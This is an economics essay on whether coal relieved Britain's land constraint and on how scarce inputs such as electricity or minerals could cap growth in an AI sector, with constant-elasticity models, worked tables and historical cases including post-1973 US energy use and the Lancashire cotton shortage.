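Landowners earned little from coal because a neighbor could usually supply more of it at about the same cost. Ricardo made the same point about farmland, which earns no rent while the best land is plentiful. An abundant resource should therefore earn little rent, however useful it is. The benefit went to the people who burned coal, and its size depends on how much more they would have paid for the next-best fuel.

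Wrigley's thesis depends on a source of energy whose supply could keep growing without becoming much more expensive. Clark and Jacks show that coal was such a source, and their figures are some of the best evidence that it eased the land limit, although they were trying to show that coal was unimportant. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a 1 percent rise in the real pithead price accompanied a 6 or 7 percent rise in output over the whole period. The supply of firewood was far less elastic.

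Their evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that growth would have stopped without coal. Growth would have stopped only if the next-best fuel had been extremely expensive or had run short, and they think it would have cost only twice as much as coal. That estimate depends on whether foreign forests could have kept up with demand. By their figures, the forests around the Baltic and in eastern Canada yielded wood equivalent to about 109 million tons of coal a year around 2000. England's coal use in the 1860s works out at about 63 million tons a year, so there would have been enough wood if loggers had matched modern output and nobody else had wanted much of it. But English coal use grew by about 2.8 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, and at that pace it would have exceeded the entire supply within 20 years.

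The blog Soft Machines objects instead that mining productivity is the wrong thing to measure, because cheap coal mattered for its effect on brewing, brickmaking, glass and chemicals. It also argues that England could afford Baltic wood in the 1860s only because coal had already made it rich. This second argument is less convincing, because Clark and Jacks find that relying on coal from abroad would have cost about the same share of GDP in the 1740s as in the 1860s.

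A more serious weakness is that Clark and Jacks treat the loss as happening only once. Four to six percent of GDP equals at least ten to fifteen years of growth at the rate British output per head rose between 1760 and 1831. Losing that much once would have delayed the Industrial Revolution without preventing it. But if expensive fuel had also discouraged invention, England would have fallen further behind its actual path every year. Stern and colleagues criticize Clark and Jacks for leaving out this effect.

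### Cities and counties near coal

If coal eased a limit on growth, places near it should have grown faster once people knew how to use it. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) tested this with the populations of European cities between 1300 and 1900. They found that cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750 but substantially faster afterward.

The method described in the 2014 version measures how far each of 2,147 cities was from the nearest of 124 major coalfields, then compares growth before and after coke smelting and steam engines spread. It controls for climate, crops, terrain, access to the sea, and anything that affected a whole country in a given period. Because mine owners might have searched for coal near cities that were already growing, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and are much older than any city.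 The effect remained, and it appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as one would expect if the technology spread from there.

They calculate that the new uses of coal explain around 60 percent of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900, and conclude that "Wrigley is right, and spectacularly so." Their evidence on where cities grew is strong, but the 60 percent figure is much less certain because it comes from comparing cities with one another. If a mill owner chose Manchester over a town without coal, the calculation counts the whole difference as growth that coal created, even though the mill might otherwise have opened in the other town. City populations are also a poor measure of incomes.

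Coal may have eased the land limit in England well before steam. In *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026) studied English county populations from 1086 to 1750. They used Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries in the 1530s, which changed how easily owners could profit from the coal under some land. They estimate that switching from wood to coal made the affected counties about 28 percent more densely populated by 1750. That is little more than 0.1 percent a year over two centuries, but it is the kind of effect Wrigley's argument predicts, since cheaper heat would allow the same acres to support more people in an economy short of land.

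This result does not really conflict with the finding that coal made no difference to cities before 1750, because most of those cities were in countries that still burned little coal. A better reason for caution is that the closure of the monasteries not only changed who controlled coal but also put a huge amount of land on the market. Bouscasse and colleagues list the closure among the possible causes of English growth after 1600. Some of the 28 percent could come from the new owners making better use of their farms.

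### Models of the switch from wood to coal

Economists have also built models in which inventors choose whether to improve machines that use wood or machines that use coal. In Stern and colleagues' model, the quantity of wood is fixed, while coal is available in any quantity at a constant price. Consumers can switch fairly easily between goods made with wood and goods made with coal (the elasticity of substitution is above 1). As the population grows, wood per worker falls and the price of wood rises. Buyers then switch to goods made with coal, and inventors improve coal-using machines because the market for them is larger. These improvements make coal even more attractive.

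The model produces a plausible industrial revolution when fitted to England from 1560 to 1900. If wood starts out abundant and the population grows slowly, inventors in the model can keep improving wood-burning technology forever, and growth stays slow. In this account, the shortage of land helped cause the Industrial Revolution by pushing inventors toward coal.

Earlier models usually assumed that coal technology was better or easier to improve. Gars and Olovsson (2019), in *Fuel for economic growth?*, find that an economy can settle into slow growth on plant fuels or fast growth on fossil fuels, but they assume that improving energy efficiency costs more with plant fuels. Stern and colleagues avoid that assumption. They still assume that wood cannot expand and coal can, which is much of what Wrigley set out to prove, and they leave out the imported firewood on which Clark and Jacks's alternative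 depends. The models show that Wrigley's account is coherent, but they are weak evidence that it is true. Even in these models, an economy that stays with wood continues to grow, though slowly.

### Land overseas

Britain could also get around its shortage of land by using land abroad. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) popularized the idea of *ghost acres*, the land a country would have needed to produce at home what it imported. Replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of sheep pasture. Adding sugar and timber brings Pomeranz's total to between 25 and 30 million acres. Wrigley had estimated that British coal in the early nineteenth century saved about 15 million acres of woodland, so by these estimates imports from the Americas did more than coal to relieve the pressure on land.

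Most of that total comes from the sheep. Without American cotton, people would have bought less cloth, worn more linen, or found cotton elsewhere, as British mills tried to do during the shortage of the 1860s. Few would have wanted to cover the country in pasture to replace every yard with wool. (The woodland estimates for coal have the same weakness.)

Counting only imports is also misleading, because Britain exported goods that saved land abroad. Dimitrios Theodoridis, Paul Warde and Astrid Kander counted both imports and exports in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization* (2018) and found that Britain was a net exporter of land in this sense except in the early nineteenth century. At that time, potash, which people made from wood ash, required more land than cotton, timber or any other import from North America. Coal generally saved more land than trade did.

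In *Made in America?* (2008), Clark, O'Rourke and Alan Taylor used a model of world trade to simulate the British economy of 1760 and 1850 with and without the New World. They found that Britain did not depend on its American trade in particular, because the rest of the world was a more important market for its textiles. In 2014 they found that cutting off all trade would have done little harm to British living standards in the 1760s but a great deal in the 1850s. If these findings are right, no single colony or crop was indispensable, but Britain increasingly needed to import food and materials.

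Imports therefore weaken the claim that coal alone freed Britain from the land limit. They also support the view that the limit was real, since by the 1850s the British could not have lived nearly as well on the produce of their own land alone.

### Ingenuity without coal

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that knowledge drove the Industrial Revolution and that resources only influenced its direction. He calls scarcity "a steering mechanism, not a *primum movens*" (a first cause) of technological progress. Without coal, in his view, the people clever enough to exploit it would have put the same effort into replacing it. They would have built more waterwheels and windmills, burned peat and wood more efficiently, and made fewer things that needed a lot of heat.

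In Ireland, one of Mokyr's examples, coal cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain, but fuel made up at most 4 percent of costs in any industry outside metalworking. Mokyr calculated that a lack of local coal raised Irish costs by no more than 10 percent, and lower wages should have more than made up for that. Expensive coal is therefore a poor explanation for Ireland's failure to industrialize. But Ireland could still buy British coal, so the example can't show how all of Europe would have managed without coal.

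An input can also make up a small share of costs because it is abundant. The historian Theo Balderston points out that between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Coal was a minor expense only because it was so cheap.

How well ingenuity could have replaced coal depends on the date. In 1800 waterwheels still provided far more power than steam engines, and spinners were already using them to run cotton mills. Iron production would have reached a limit before cotton production. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, covering half of Britain with trees for charcoal would have allowed an output of at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. Actual output in 1800 was 180,000 tonnes, which would have required about 7 percent of Britain's land at the same yield. By 1850 output was 2.5 million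 tonnes. If it grew at a steady rate between those dates, it would have passed the charcoal limit in the late 1830s, when Britain was building its railways. Britain could have imported iron, as it had done before, but the countries producing it would still have needed fuel.

The model by Bouscasse and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much productivity growth could have raised wages and output if land had stayed as important as it was before 1760. Higher wages let more people marry and more children survive, but the effect was weak. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so prosperity could last for centuries. In the version that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade, as in 1600–1800, would eventually double real wages compared with an economy with no productivity growth. Wages would then level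 off, while population and total output would keep growing by about 0.6 percent a year. If productivity grew by 6 percent a decade, as this version estimates for 1810–1870, wages would eventually quadruple and output would grow by about 1.2 percent a year.

Such an economy would have been impressive by any earlier standard, but it would have grown much more slowly than the real one, whose population alone was growing 1.7 percent a year in the early nineteenth century. The scenario also assumes that people could have kept finding ways to get more from the same land indefinitely. Wrigley doubted this because no earlier economy had done so. Mokyr would reply that Britain had scientific knowledge that earlier economies lacked.

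The evidence best supports the claim that coal eased the land limit. Coal prices, rents and the growth of cities all support it, as do Clark and Jacks's own data. The claim that land held England back is nearly as well supported for the centuries before 1600, but by 1800 the country had been growing despite that limit for two hundred years. The evidence that growth would have stopped without coal is much weaker. England would more likely have grown slowly and relied more on foreign land, and the difference from its actual growth would have become large only in the nineteenth century.

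## When a slow-growing input caps growth, and when it only costs more

Much of the dispute over coal was about how well Baltic wood, waterwheels or other alternatives could have replaced it. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and a model with two inputs shows why it matters whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### A model with two inputs

Suppose a new sector makes its output, Y, from K, the machines it accumulates, and E, an input it buys from the old economy. For AI, K could be chips and E electricity. A *constant-elasticity production function* combines them like this:

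Y = [(1 − a) × K^ρ + a × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same in this formula however scarce E becomes. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^(1−a) × E^a. If K, E and Y all start at 1, a is E's initial cost share.

In a competitive market, the price of an input equals what one more unit of it adds to output. It follows that output grows at the average of the growth rates of K and E, weighted by their cost shares at that moment. The cost shares themselves change as K and E grow:

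(E's share) / (K's share) = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/E)^((1 − σ)/σ)

If K always grows faster than E, then K/E rises without limit, and the exponent decides what that does to the shares.

If the elasticity is below 1, the exponent is positive, so E's share rises toward 100 percent and the sector's growth falls to E's growth rate, which acts as a cap. If E were the faster input, K would set the cap instead. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the exponent is zero, so the shares stay constant and output keeps growing at the same weighted average. If it is above 1, E's share falls toward zero and output ends up growing as fast as K.

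Suppose K doubles every year, E grows 10 percent a year, and E starts with a cost share of 10 percent. The table compares elasticities of 0.5 and 1. It gives the price of E in units of the sector's own output, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Year | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | E's cost share, elasticity 0.5 | Price of E, elasticity 0.5 | Growth, elasticity 1 | Price of E, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
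| 1 | 85% | 17% | 2.8 | 88% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 64% | 40% | 16 | 88% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 38% | 69% | 47 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 21% | 88% | 77 | 88% | 43 |
| 10 | 12% | 98% | 96 | 88% | 217 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output after ten years is 25 times its original level. With an elasticity of 1, it is 563 times its original level, and E's share stays at 10 percent throughout. With an elasticity of 2, growth rises from 90 percent in the first year to 99 percent in the tenth. E's share falls to 0.6 percent in that case, although its price still rises 18-fold.

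Growth in the first year is 85, 88 or 90 percent, depending on the elasticity. These figures are too close to tell which path the sector is on.

A steep price rise does not show that E caps growth. By the tenth year, the price of E has risen more than twice as much with an elasticity of 1, where growth never slows, as with an elasticity of 0.5, where it does. With an elasticity of 1, the price keeps climbing because the sector keeps producing more per unit of E and can pay more for it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price levels off at 100 times its starting point because E already takes nearly all the revenue and output per unit of E has stopped growing. So a price that has stopped rising does not prove that the shortage is over.

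A rising cost share together with slowing growth is a better sign of a cap. It can still mislead, for example if demand weakens just as a supplier gains the power to charge more.

Growth may also take a long time to reach the cap. In the example, where the elasticity is 0.5, E accounts for half of all costs after 3.7 years. With an elasticity of 0.8 this would take 15 years, and with 0.9, 33 years. Starting from a smaller cost share adds surprisingly little time. If E started at 1 percent of costs instead of 10 percent, it would reach half after 7.7 years, only four years later. A small cost share today is therefore weak evidence that an input will not matter.

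The assumption that K doubles every year is generous to the new sector. With an elasticity of 0.5, an extra machine in the tenth year adds about 1/1,600 of what it added at the start, and investors would have stopped doubling their purchases long before then. But if they cut the growth of K to 10 percent a year, output would still eventually grow by the same 10 percent, because investing more than that would not change the cap.

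### Getting more output from each unit

A sector can also grow by using its scarce input, E, more efficiently. If output per unit of E rises by 40 percent a year and the supply of E grows by 10 percent, the effective supply of E grows by 54 percent (1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54). With an elasticity of 0.5, the sector's growth then falls slowly toward 54 percent a year instead of 10 percent. In the tenth year it is still growing by 72 percent, and its output is about 450 times its starting level, compared with 25 times without the efficiency gains.

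This effect could be large for AI, but its size depends on what counts as output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate US AI production in three ways. They first convert the electricity that AI data centers use into hours of use for each type of chip. One estimate multiplies these hours by the chips' rental prices to get spending on computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144 percent a year. Another multiplies them by the chips' speed to get raw computation, which grew about 213 percent a year.

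The third measure adjusts for quality. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell about 97 percent a year per *token*, the word fragment used to measure text. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell 94 percent a year, or 16-fold. Dividing spending by this price gives 39-fold annual growth in the output of running models. For the other half of computing, which goes into training models and research, Korinek and McKelvey assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. Combining both halves gives quality-adjusted growth of nearly 2,300 percent a year.

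They also estimate that the electricity bill rose from $2.3 billion to $11.9 billion over the same two years. Comparing each measure of output with that bill gives three very different rates of efficiency improvement:

| Measure of AI output | Growth from 2023 to 2025 | Gain per dollar of electricity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 5.9-fold | 7% |
| Raw computation | 9.8-fold | 38% |
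| Quality-adjusted output | about 570-fold | about 950% |

If electricity for AI grew only 10 percent a year and nothing could replace it, these gains would allow output to grow by 18 percent a year measured by spending, and 52 percent measured by raw computation. On the quality-adjusted measure, effective electricity would grow more than tenfold a year, much faster than chips have been growing, so electricity would not be the limit.

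The quality-adjusted figure measures how much cheaper it has become to get an answer of a fixed standard, so it exaggerates the relief if buyers respond to cheaper AI by wanting more computation. A company that was happy with the answers of 2023 could now get them with a small fraction of the electricity. But companies have used the savings to run more queries, get longer answers and train better models, and the electricity bill rose fivefold in two years. The output they were willing to pay for grew only slightly faster than the electricity used to produce it.

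Even if electricity had been truly limited, the efficiency gains would have had some value, because companies could have kept to simpler uses and got far more from each kilowatt-hour than in 2023. How much value is uncertain, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between scores on standard tests and economic value is unclear. As an upper bound, they calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every quality improvement had passed straight into final output.

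Their figures also allow a rough check for a cap. Electricity was about 6.3 percent of spending on computing in 2023, 6.5 percent in 2024 and 5.4 percent in 2025, while spending kept growing at almost the same pace. Because electricity's share did not rise overall and growth did not slow, electricity does not seem to have been capping AI during those years. The check is weak because the electricity bill assumes average industrial prices, which would miss any premium that data centers paid to get power quickly.

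### When the machines have to come out of output

The example with an elasticity of 1 depends heavily on K doubling every year regardless of the sector's output. If the sector has to buy its machines with a constant share of its own output, K can't outgrow output for long. Each year's output then pays for a smaller percentage increase in K, and growth falls from 88 percent a year to 50 percent after ten years, 21 percent after fifty, and eventually 10 percent, the rate at which E grows. These figures leave out wear and tear on the machines. So an elasticity of 1 prevents a cap only if something such as steadily cheaper machines or outside money keeps K growing quickly. With an elasticity of 2, reinvestment alone is enough, and growth settles at about 75 percent a year.

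The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the more severe case in which the scarce input does not grow at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and advancing technology lets machines take over more and more complex ones. They add a fixed factor M, which stands for minerals or matter, with an elasticity of 1. Once labor is no longer scarce, output is

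Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1−α)

where A is productivity and L is labor. An extra machine adds less and less as K grows, because the same M has to serve more machines. People stop adding to K when the return no longer compensates them for waiting and for wear and tear. Output then stops growing.

At that point workers earn only what a machine doing the same work would earn, and machines' earnings have fallen too. In a simulation where the fixed factor, M, gets 10 percent of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor has lost its scarcity value after 25 years. Without the fixed factor, wages could have kept rising as long as enough tasks remained for people.

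Growth must eventually stop in this model, but it may stop very late. When M's share is 10 percent, doubling K lowers its return by only about 7 percent. If the return starts at twice the level investors require, K can grow roughly a thousandfold before investment ends. With a share of 30 percent, K could grow only tenfold. If the elasticity were below 1, growth would stop much sooner because M's share would rise as K grew.

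This extension also keeps productivity constant. In another part of the paper, machines automate research as well, and output grows explosively. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors eventually to limit both production and research, but they leave modeling both effects to others. They also find it hard to say which scarce inputs will matter most. They point out that chips and chip factories could be short-term bottlenecks, but investment can increase the supply of both, unlike some of the raw materials in chips.

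### How much research can make up for

Productivity growth could offset a fixed input if a larger economy also does more research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how much scarcity this productivity growth could offset. They ask whether AI that can replace human workers could cause "explosive growth", meaning that the world economy grows by 30 percent a year.

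The condition depends on *returns to scale*. Suppose that doubling every input that investment can increase, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^d. If production needs no other inputs, d is 1, because a second identical set of factories, machines and AI workers should produce as much as the first. If production also needs land or another fixed input, d is lower.

Productivity, A, grows through research, but new ideas get harder to find:

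growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

A grows at a steady rate only if research spending rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. A then grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that this ratio, r, is about 0.32 for the US economy.

The threshold follows from adding up the sources of growth. Suppose output grows at rate g, and the economy spends constant shares of it on research and on new inputs. Research spending then grows at g, which makes productivity grow at r × g. The inputs also grow at g and contribute d × g. If r + d equals 1, the two contributions add up to g, and growth can continue at a constant rate. If r + d is greater than 1, they add up to more than g, so growth keeps accelerating. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates only if d is greater than 0.68.

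In a Cobb-Douglas economy with constant returns to all inputs together, growth can accelerate only if the inputs that investment can't increase receive less than 32 percent of income. The fixed factor in Korinek and Suh's model receives only 10 percent, so adding research at Bloom's rate would make growth accelerate instead of stagnate.

Below the threshold, output still grows in the long run if the scarce input is growing slowly. By the same accounting, its long-run growth rate is (1 − d)/(1 − r − d) times that of the scarce input. If d is 0.5, output grows 2.8 times as fast as the scarce input.

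The threshold's biggest weakness is that it treats d as constant. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, d falls as the scarce input takes a larger share of costs. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, K's share drops from 90 percent to below 68 percent during the third year and to 2 percent by the tenth. An economy's own growth can therefore take it from well above the threshold to below it. Once d is close to zero, research at Bloom's rate would raise growth only from 10 percent, the scarce input's growth rate, to about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that inputs like machines and land might complement each other this strongly, and that today's returns to scale may be a poor guide to an economy short of a different input.

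The result also assumes that ideas multiply the productivity of everything, including the scarce input. The paper's appendix derives a more general condition without that assumption. If d is 1, this condition guarantees explosive growth only when r is more than one half, so an r of 0.32 is too low. The result therefore depends heavily on whether future research keeps finding ways to use less of the scarce input.

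Erdil and Besiroglu write that even in an economy that clears the threshold, the acceleration could be brief and end before growth reaches 30 percent a year. They still think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, where "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent. Their reasons include that current returns to scale are well above 0.68 and that, they estimate, land and sunlight leave a lot of room for growth.

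They treat slow construction separately, because a delay reduces growth without capping it. In their model, actual investment gradually catches up with desired investment. If an economy could grow by 30 percent a year with no delay, an average delay of five years would cut that to about 16 percent, and a delay of 17 years, the time it takes to open a copper mine, would cut it to about 10 percent. Either rate could continue indefinitely. In reality, only some inputs take that long, but a mine also produces nothing until it opens, so its delay is worse than the gradual one in the model.

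### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get so cheap that people spend less on them in total, even while consuming more. Spending shifts toward services whose productivity grows slowly, which holds back overall growth. Economists call this effect *Baumol's cost disease*.

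Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, the economy combines many tasks with an elasticity below 1. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest, so labor corresponds to E.

As machines multiply, automated goods become cheaper and their share of income falls. But as machines take over more tasks, that share rises. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the two effects can balance. In one simulation, the share of income going to machines settles at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks left to people approaches zero.

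Growth can continue in this model even with a fixed number of workers, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as making labor 4 percent more productive each year. A sector short of electricians or copper could similarly find substitutes in one use after another and keep the scarce supply for uses where nothing else works. Growth would slow once the sector ran out of uses where it could substitute something else.

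### Weak links

Economists describe tasks with an elasticity below 1 as *weak links*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that now make up a share s of costs, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

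Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by only about 2 percent. If all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by 50 percent. With the preferred elasticity of 0.3, it would rise by less than 20 percent.

In the two-input example, K initially accounts for 90 percent of costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that even an infinite number of machines could raise output only tenfold for a given amount of E. The limit would be 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and a billionfold with 0.9, so even when the elasticity is below 1, the cap may be too high to matter.

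These limits assume that no more of the scarce input becomes available. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If machines do 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise 100-fold instead of tenfold, because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. A new sector gets a similar benefit when it draws electricity or copper away from other users.

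Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are well below 1. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity is below 1, the income share of an input that grows much faster than the rest should fall. But those computers needed people to use them, and AI that can replace those people might behave differently.

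The history of automation suggests that growth depends on automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT to judge how far businesses had automated each task in each period, and the results are sensitive to its answers. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

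Their simulations of the future depend even more on how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But for decades before that, output is almost the same as it would be with full automation.

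### Bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit both stay within bounds. Restrepo gives energy production as an example of work that is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality as an example of supplementary work.

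Under Restrepo's definition, a bottleneck may become more and more expensive without capping growth. Suppose the supply of E is fixed in the two-input model and the elasticity is 2. As K grows, the value of an extra unit of E rises without limit, so E counts as a bottleneck, yet output keeps growing almost as fast as K. Even if energy or copper is a bottleneck in this sense, it will cap growth only if the elasticity is below 1 or the sector has no other way to keep K growing.

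Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work and that the supply of computation grows without limit. He proves that machines will then take over all bottleneck work and that output will grow as fast as computation. Leaving that work to a fixed number of people would be wasteful because everything else would be expanding.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one of these assumptions and supposes that machines can never do some essential physical work. Output then grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of computation and labor, where labor growth includes improvements in workers' productivity. With equal weights, output still grows about 10 percent a year if computation grows 22 percent a year and labor does not grow. This result follows from Bara's use of a Cobb-Douglas function. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the need for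 the same physical work would bring growth to a halt.

Restrepo's result shows what full automation could do, but it takes the growth of computation as given. For physical work, Restrepo suggests treating energy and computation as a single bundle that expands over time. A shortage of electricity or chips would slow that expansion, and the theorem does not rule this out.

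## How buyers and suppliers respond to a scarce input over time

The two-input model uses a single elasticity of substitution, but in practice the elasticity depends on how long buyers have had to adjust. A bakery with a gas oven can save very little gas this week, whatever the price. When the oven wears out, the baker can buy an electric one, and in fifteen years bakers may be able to buy ovens that nobody has designed yet.

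### Why substitution takes time

A machine's designers can choose how much fuel, metal or labor it will use per unit of output, but once it is built, its owner can change little except how many hours it runs. Economists call this *putty-clay*, because the design is soft until the machine is built and hard afterward.

Suppose the price of an input doubles, and machines that need 40 percent less of it are already on sale. Machines last 15 years, so an industry of constant size replaces a fifteenth of them each year. The table compares that industry with a sector that doubles its stock of machines every year.

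| Years after the price doubles | Input saved, steady industry | Implied elasticity | Input saved, doubling sector | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.21 | 39% | 0.71 |
| 15 | 40% | 0.74 | 40% | 0.74 |

Fast growth helps a sector adapt because most of its equipment is new at any given time. Older industries that compete for the same input adjust much more slowly.

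The oil price increases of 1973 and 1979 made this delay familiar. According to *Nonrenewable Resource Allocation under Intertemporally Dependent Demand*, economists often argued that buyers were still responding several years later, partly because firms had to modify their processes and then order and install new equipment. The table also assumes that better machines already exist, and the response takes longer if someone has to invent them first.

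### American energy use after 1973

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012) uses US data from 1949 to 2009 to study both the quick and slow responses. Its production function has the same form as the two-input model, with fossil energy as one input and a bundle of capital and labor as the other. Each input has its own level of technology, so businesses can learn to get more from a barrel of oil without getting more from a worker.

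Nobody can observe the level of energy-saving technology directly, but any assumed elasticity σ implies one:

energy-saving technology = constant × (Y/E) × (energy's share of income)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Hassler and colleagues looked for the elasticity, σ, that makes the implied energy technology change smoothly from year to year, since know-how rarely improves sharply and then collapses. If σ is 0.8, their formula raises energy's share to the power −4. When the price of oil doubles and firms keep using the same amount, energy's share doubles too, and the formula implies that energy technology has suddenly become 16 times worse. With the actual data, the same σ implies that energy technology improved more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998. If σ is 0.02, a doubling of energy's share changes the implied technology by only about 1 percent.

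The best estimate of the elasticity is 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within a year, American businesses needed almost the same amount of energy to produce the same output across the range of prices they faced. Känzig and Williamson's *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change* uses sudden changes in energy prices to trace how demand responds, and estimates a similarly low elasticity of 0.026 within a quarter.

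The longer-run response was much larger. Energy-saving technology improved by only 0.15 percent a year up to 1973, and by 2.44 percent a year afterward. At the later rate, a business needs about 30 percent less energy for the same output after 15 years. The technology improved fastest between 1973 and 1981, at 3.69 percent a year, and progress slowed when energy prices fell. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) finds a similar pattern across countries, including little improvement in the Netherlands while the country had plenty of natural gas.

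These savings seem to have slowed other technical progress. In the US data, each extra percentage point of growth in capital-and-labor-saving technology goes with 1.23 points less growth in energy-saving technology. This suggests that the two compete for the same researchers, as Hassler and colleagues assume in their model. When energy is 5 percent of costs, giving up 1 percent of progress on everything else to save 1.23 percent of energy is not worthwhile. The trade improves as energy's share rises, and it breaks even at a share of about 45 percent. Shifts in research then hold the share there. An elasticity of 1 would also produce a constant share, so an economy with almost no ability to substitute in any one year can behave over decades as if it could substitute considerably.

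Energy's long-run share is very uncertain. The 2012 version put it near one half if oil was the only energy source, and just below 30 percent if there was an alternative. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), by the same economists, lowered the estimate to a little under 10 percent, compared with 100 percent if nobody did energy-saving research. The lower figure fits the 1970s better, because energy-saving research rose sharply when energy's share was far below 45 percent.

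High prices may also have mattered less than they seem to. Känzig and Williamson find that energy price shocks explain only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. They attribute most of the rest to breakthroughs unrelated to prices, perhaps including those from government efficiency programs. Price shocks encouraged energy-saving inventions, but they also caused recessions and crowded out other innovation.

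Energy, too, may remain hard to replace even over long periods. Stern and Kander (2011) studied 200 years of Swedish data and found an elasticity of substitution below 1 between energy and the capital-labor bundle. If that is right, an economy short of energy can keep growing quickly only if its energy efficiency keeps improving quickly. American energy efficiency improved far too slowly after the oil shocks to support a sector trying to grow by 30 percent a year. Even at the 1973–81 pace of improvement, an energy supply growing 3 percent a year would support growth of less than 7 percent. AI's raw computation per dollar of electricity has been rising much faster than American energy efficiency did then.

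### The Lancashire cotton shortage

The American Civil War quickly cut off the supply of cotton, the main raw material of the world's leading industry. Cotton textiles were Britain's largest export and employed 456,646 people in England and Wales in 1861. Britain imported all its raw cotton, with 77 percent coming from the United States and 17 percent from India in 1860. The North began blockading Southern ports in April 1861, and the blockade tightened as its navy grew.

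According to Hanlon's *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2014), British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. The prices of all varieties of raw cotton rose sharply and stayed high until they began to fall in 1866. Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that mills cut production because they had already made too much cloth. Hanlon rejects this because imports fell so far and mills ran down their stocks of cotton.

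India's share of British cotton imports jumped to 74 percent in 1862, but its cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fiber. American saw gins, the machines that removed seeds, cut the short Indian fibers even shorter. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. Hanlon estimates from the rise in waste as mills switched to Indian cotton that the mills lost 22 percent of its weight, compared with 9.6 percent for other cotton.

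Inventors turned to these problems. Hanlon sorted British patents for preparing and spinning machinery into 22 types, three of which mattered most for Indian cotton: machines that opened and beat the compressed cotton, carding devices that removed dirt, and gins. These three made up 4 to 6 percent of the patents before the war. Their share passed 15 percent during the war and fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Relative to the other 19 types, patents for the three roughly tripled. To check whether this was chance, Hanlon repeated the comparison for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, and almost none showed an increase as large.

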